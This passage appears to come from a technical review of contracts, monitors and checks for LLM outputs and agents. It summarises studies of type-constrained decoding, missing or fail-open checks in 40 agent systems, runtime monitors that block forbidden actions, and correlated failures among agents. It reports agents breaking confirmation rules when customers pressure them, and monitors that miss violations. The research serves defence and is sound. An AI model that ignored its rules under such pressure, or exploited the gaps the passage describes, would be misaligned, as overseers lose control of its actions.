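Constrained decoding can ensure that a model writes code with correct syntax, but this prevents few compilation errors. Mündler and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from open models were syntax errors. The rest were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects a string.

In one of their examples, CodeLlama 34B is writing a function to test whether a text represents an integer. It has converted the text to a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. Without constraints, the model continues with `, 10)`, which has correct syntax but doesn't compile because `parseInt` expects a string.

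An ordinary type checker can't prevent this, because it only checks complete programs. The decoder must determine whether the unfinished expression could still become a string. It searches the operations available on each type and finds that numbers have a `toString` method, which returns a string. It therefore rejects the comma and allows a dot, and the model continues with `.toString()`.

Mündler and colleagues built this for a large part of TypeScript and tested it on standard programming problems with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote new code or translated it from another language, compilation errors fell by more than half. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in relative terms, so a model that had solved 60 per cent of the problems would now solve about 62 or 63 per cent. When the task was to repair code that didn't compile,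 the relative gain averaged 37 per cent.

A well-typed answer can still be false. A reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia can be perfectly valid JSON.

### What 40 agent systems check

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines how 40 popular open-source agents check their models. Agents are programs that let a language model choose actions such as editing files or running commands. These 40 contain 496 call sites, where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the model outputs, 48 per cent determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73 per cent of those never reach a person.

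Existing code shows which checks a program has but not which ones it lacks. Weng and colleagues therefore had AI agents write two contracts for each task that a call site performs. One agent derived the expected contract from a description of the task, without seeing the code. Another extracted the implemented contract from the code, without seeing the expected one. A third agent compared the two. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the results at every stage, making 17,428 judgements in total.

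The study grades each constraint by how strongly the program enforces it. The examples here are for a rule that an agent must not delete files:

| Assurance level | How the program enforces the rule | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model not to delete files | A model error, or text that persuades the model to ignore the request |
| Code-checked | Rejects any request to delete a file | A bug in the check |
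| Capability-bound | Gives the model no means of deleting files | Nothing the model does |

The programs enforced 78 per cent of their constraints at one of the two stronger levels. But 67 per cent of the constraints that belonged to the request, such as instructions and output formats, appeared only in the prompt. These included 268 constraints on the reply's form that code could have tested. In one financial agent, the prompt specified at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checked only that the reply contained a tool call.

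Sixty-three per cent of the constraints in the expected contracts were unmet. The most common problem, affecting 39 per cent of all expected constraints, was a check that covered only some values or program paths. Another 15 per cent had no counterpart in the code. Postconditions were unmet most often, at 72 per cent.

Although 82 per cent of call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, only 5.3 per cent met their whole contract. Many programs tested whether they could read a reply but not whether its content was acceptable, such as whether the proposed action was one of those on offer. Some checks failed open, so an error counted as approval. In one agent, a policy check allowed an action if the judging model's reply was empty or unreadable.

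The 5.3 per cent figure reflects a strict standard. A typical task had four expected constraints, and if each had an independent 37 per cent chance of being met, only about 2 per cent of tasks would meet all four. Writing the expected contracts also required judgement, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might include slightly different constraints.

Weng and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the gaps had no effect on security, for example because a later check caught the bad value or because the only result was a failed run. In the rest, they identified 60 distinct faults that adding the missing constraint would prevent or reduce, and 38 of these caused a problem when tested. For each of the 38, they wrote a patch that enforced the constraint in code. Every patch stopped the original problem, and 23 removed the risk completely. The others left some risk, in some cases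 because the constraint depended on the meaning of a text.

Fifteen of the 22 faults that never caused a problem were harmless because the model or its hosting service would not produce the bad value. A developer who switched to another model could lose this protection without changing any code.

### Contracts on sequences of actions

Some rules concern the order of actions. For example, a company may allow refunds only after approval. To enforce such a rule, a program needs a record of what the agent has already done.

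In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write these rules in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "next" and "eventually". Their system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into an automaton, a machine whose state changes with each action. In their example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent has approval but requests $50, ContrAgent blocks the request before the refund happens and returns the reason to the agent.

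Each contract also includes an assumption about the agent's environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid information. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment instead of the agent, much as Meyer blames the caller for a broken precondition.

Rules about the future are harder to enforce. If every refund requires a later confirmation, no single action violates the rule, since the agent could always send the confirmation next. ContrAgent can't force the agent to act, so when the session ends it reminds the agent of anything still outstanding and records a violation if the agent doesn't do it.

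*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) restricts which tools an agent can choose. A protocol lists the stages of a conversation and the tools that the agent may use at each. At every turn, the program offers the model only the tools listed for the current stage, which makes the rule capability-bound. Concordat also applies a version of Liskov and Wing's rule for replacements. For example, if a developer writes a specialised refund agent that could skip a required approval, Concordat rejects it when the developer defines it.

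*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof before the agent acts. The model writes a plan with branches for different results, and Dafny checks that every path follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. Since the model may depart from the plan, a monitor also checks every action against the rules. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can see from the plan what else it could do.

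| System | Test | Rule-following, against the comparison | Task success, against the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | 280 customer-service tasks | Prevented 98% of forbidden outcomes, against 32% with no rules | 90% of permitted tasks, against 91% |
| Concordat | Airline tasks with impatient customers | No unconfirmed changes, against 13 of 50 runs with GPT-4.1 and 29 of 128 with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22 of 50 runs against 20, and 105 of 128 against 112 |
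| Soteria | 207 tasks on three benchmarks, four models | No violations, against at least 7% of tasks with violations for every alternative | 88% of airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, against 56% for the best alternative |

ContrAgent's test also included other ways of applying the rules. Putting them in the prompt prevented 94 per cent of the forbidden outcomes but reduced success on permitted tasks to 64 per cent. Asking a second model to judge each action prevented 98 per cent, but success fell to 24 per cent because the judge blocked so many actions. With a weaker agent model, rules in the prompt prevented only 45 per cent, while ContrAgent still prevented 98 per cent.

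In the Concordat test, the airline's policy required an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Simulated customers pressured the agent by telling it to stop asking and just do it, but said yes if it asked again. The ordinary agent obeyed the rule with cooperative customers but often broke it under pressure. The benchmark's scoring missed most of these violations because the booking still ended up as the customer wanted. In one set of runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change received full marks. The differences in task success were not statistically significant.

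Concordat and Soteria had zero violations partly because each system enforced the same definition that the researchers used to count violations. Concordat looks for words such as "yes" in the customer's message, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". For Soteria, He and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into formulas, then checked the formulas by hand. An agent that obeys every formula can still break a policy if a formula misstates it, and the researchers corrected some formulas while auditing the results.

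In Soteria, the monitor provides the guarantee and the plan mainly helps the agent finish. When He and colleagues tested verified plans without the monitor on GPT-5.4-mini, 20 per cent of the airline tasks had violations. On airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria cost $0.80 per task, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent. Soteria also completed fewer tasks on a benchmark of long office and computing tasks, 18.6 per cent compared with 30.2 per cent for the unguarded agent. However, the unguarded agent completed only 11.6 per cent of the tasks without breaking a rule.

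### Chaining probabilistic contracts

Some properties can't be enforced at every step, and a developer may know only that each step succeeds with a certain probability. If twenty steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the probability that all twenty succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Without independence, it is still at least 80 per cent, since failure probabilities at worst add up. In general, for m steps with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ,

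P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1).

The lowest value occurs when no two steps fail in the same run. If every step fails in the same runs, 99 per cent of runs succeed. The two lower figures are close here because failures are rare. With four steps at 75 per cent each, 32 per cent of runs succeed if failures are independent, but the guaranteed minimum from the formula is 0.

The 82 per cent figure can also hold without assuming independence. Suppose the 99 per cent applies to every input that satisfies the precondition, each step supplies a valid input to the next, and every reply is a fresh random draw. Each step then succeeds with probability at least 0.99 whatever happened earlier, so the probability that all the steps succeed is at least 82 per cent. An average of 99 per cent over typical inputs isn't enough, because earlier steps may lead to the inputs on which the model fails.

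If every step has a correct check and a valid fallback, the contracts always hold, however long the chain is, but a longer chain is more likely to use a fallback. If each step independently falls back 1 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of twenty-step runs include at least one fallback and may not finish the task.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose combining probabilistic contracts at three stages. For a robot, the first covers its plan, the second whether its surroundings are suitable, and the third its movements. If each holds with probability 99 per cent, all three hold with probability at least 97 per cent. Estimating these probabilities from records in which events affect one another remains an open problem.

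### Measuring whether agents fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) define a probabilistic contract for a whole session. The agent must meet two requirements, each with probability at least p: it never breaks a hard rule, and it recovers from any larger lapse in its soft rules within k steps. They then tested whether two agents break hard rules independently.

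One experiment consisted of 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both agents' work. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was the same model in a third of the tasks, a smaller model from the same company in another third, and a model from a different company in the rest.

When the two agents used copies of the same model, the first failed on 39.4 per cent of the tasks and the second on 37.2 per cent. Both failed on 36.3 per cent, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90 per cent.

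This dependence helps a chain in which both agents must succeed. Both succeeded on 59.7 per cent of the tasks, whereas 38.1 per cent would be expected if their successes were independent, and the formula above guarantees only 23.4 per cent. But the dependence hurts a system in which one agent is supposed to make up for the other's failures. Independently written versions of ordinary software have the same weakness, as Littlewood and Strigini noted.

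Using a different model reduced the dependence significantly but left it strong. When at least one agent failed, both failed in 74 per cent of cases with the smaller model from the same company and 79 per cent with the model from another company. The smaller model failed more often on its own, which lowers its percentage. After allowing for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models.

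Some of this could be because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But agents that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together. No model judged another's replies in the experiment, so the results don't measure how many errors such a judge would miss. They do give a reason to doubt that a second copy of the same model is an independent check.

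The simplest way to avoid assuming independence is to run the whole chain and count how often it succeeds. In another test, four agents running the same model all succeeded on 53.3 per cent of 717 tasks, which supports a lower bound of about 50 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If developers know only how often smaller groups of agents succeed together, they can find the lowest overall success rate among all joint distributions that fit those figures. With rates for single agents and pairs, this gave a lower bound of 24.6 per cent. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2 per cent.

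Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can give a higher bound, but that bound isn't guaranteed to hold. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates matched such a model exactly, but all three succeeded together less often than the model predicted. With 2,000 tasks per trial, the model's lower bound was above the true success rate in 198 of 200 trials. More data made this worse because the bound converged on the wrong value.
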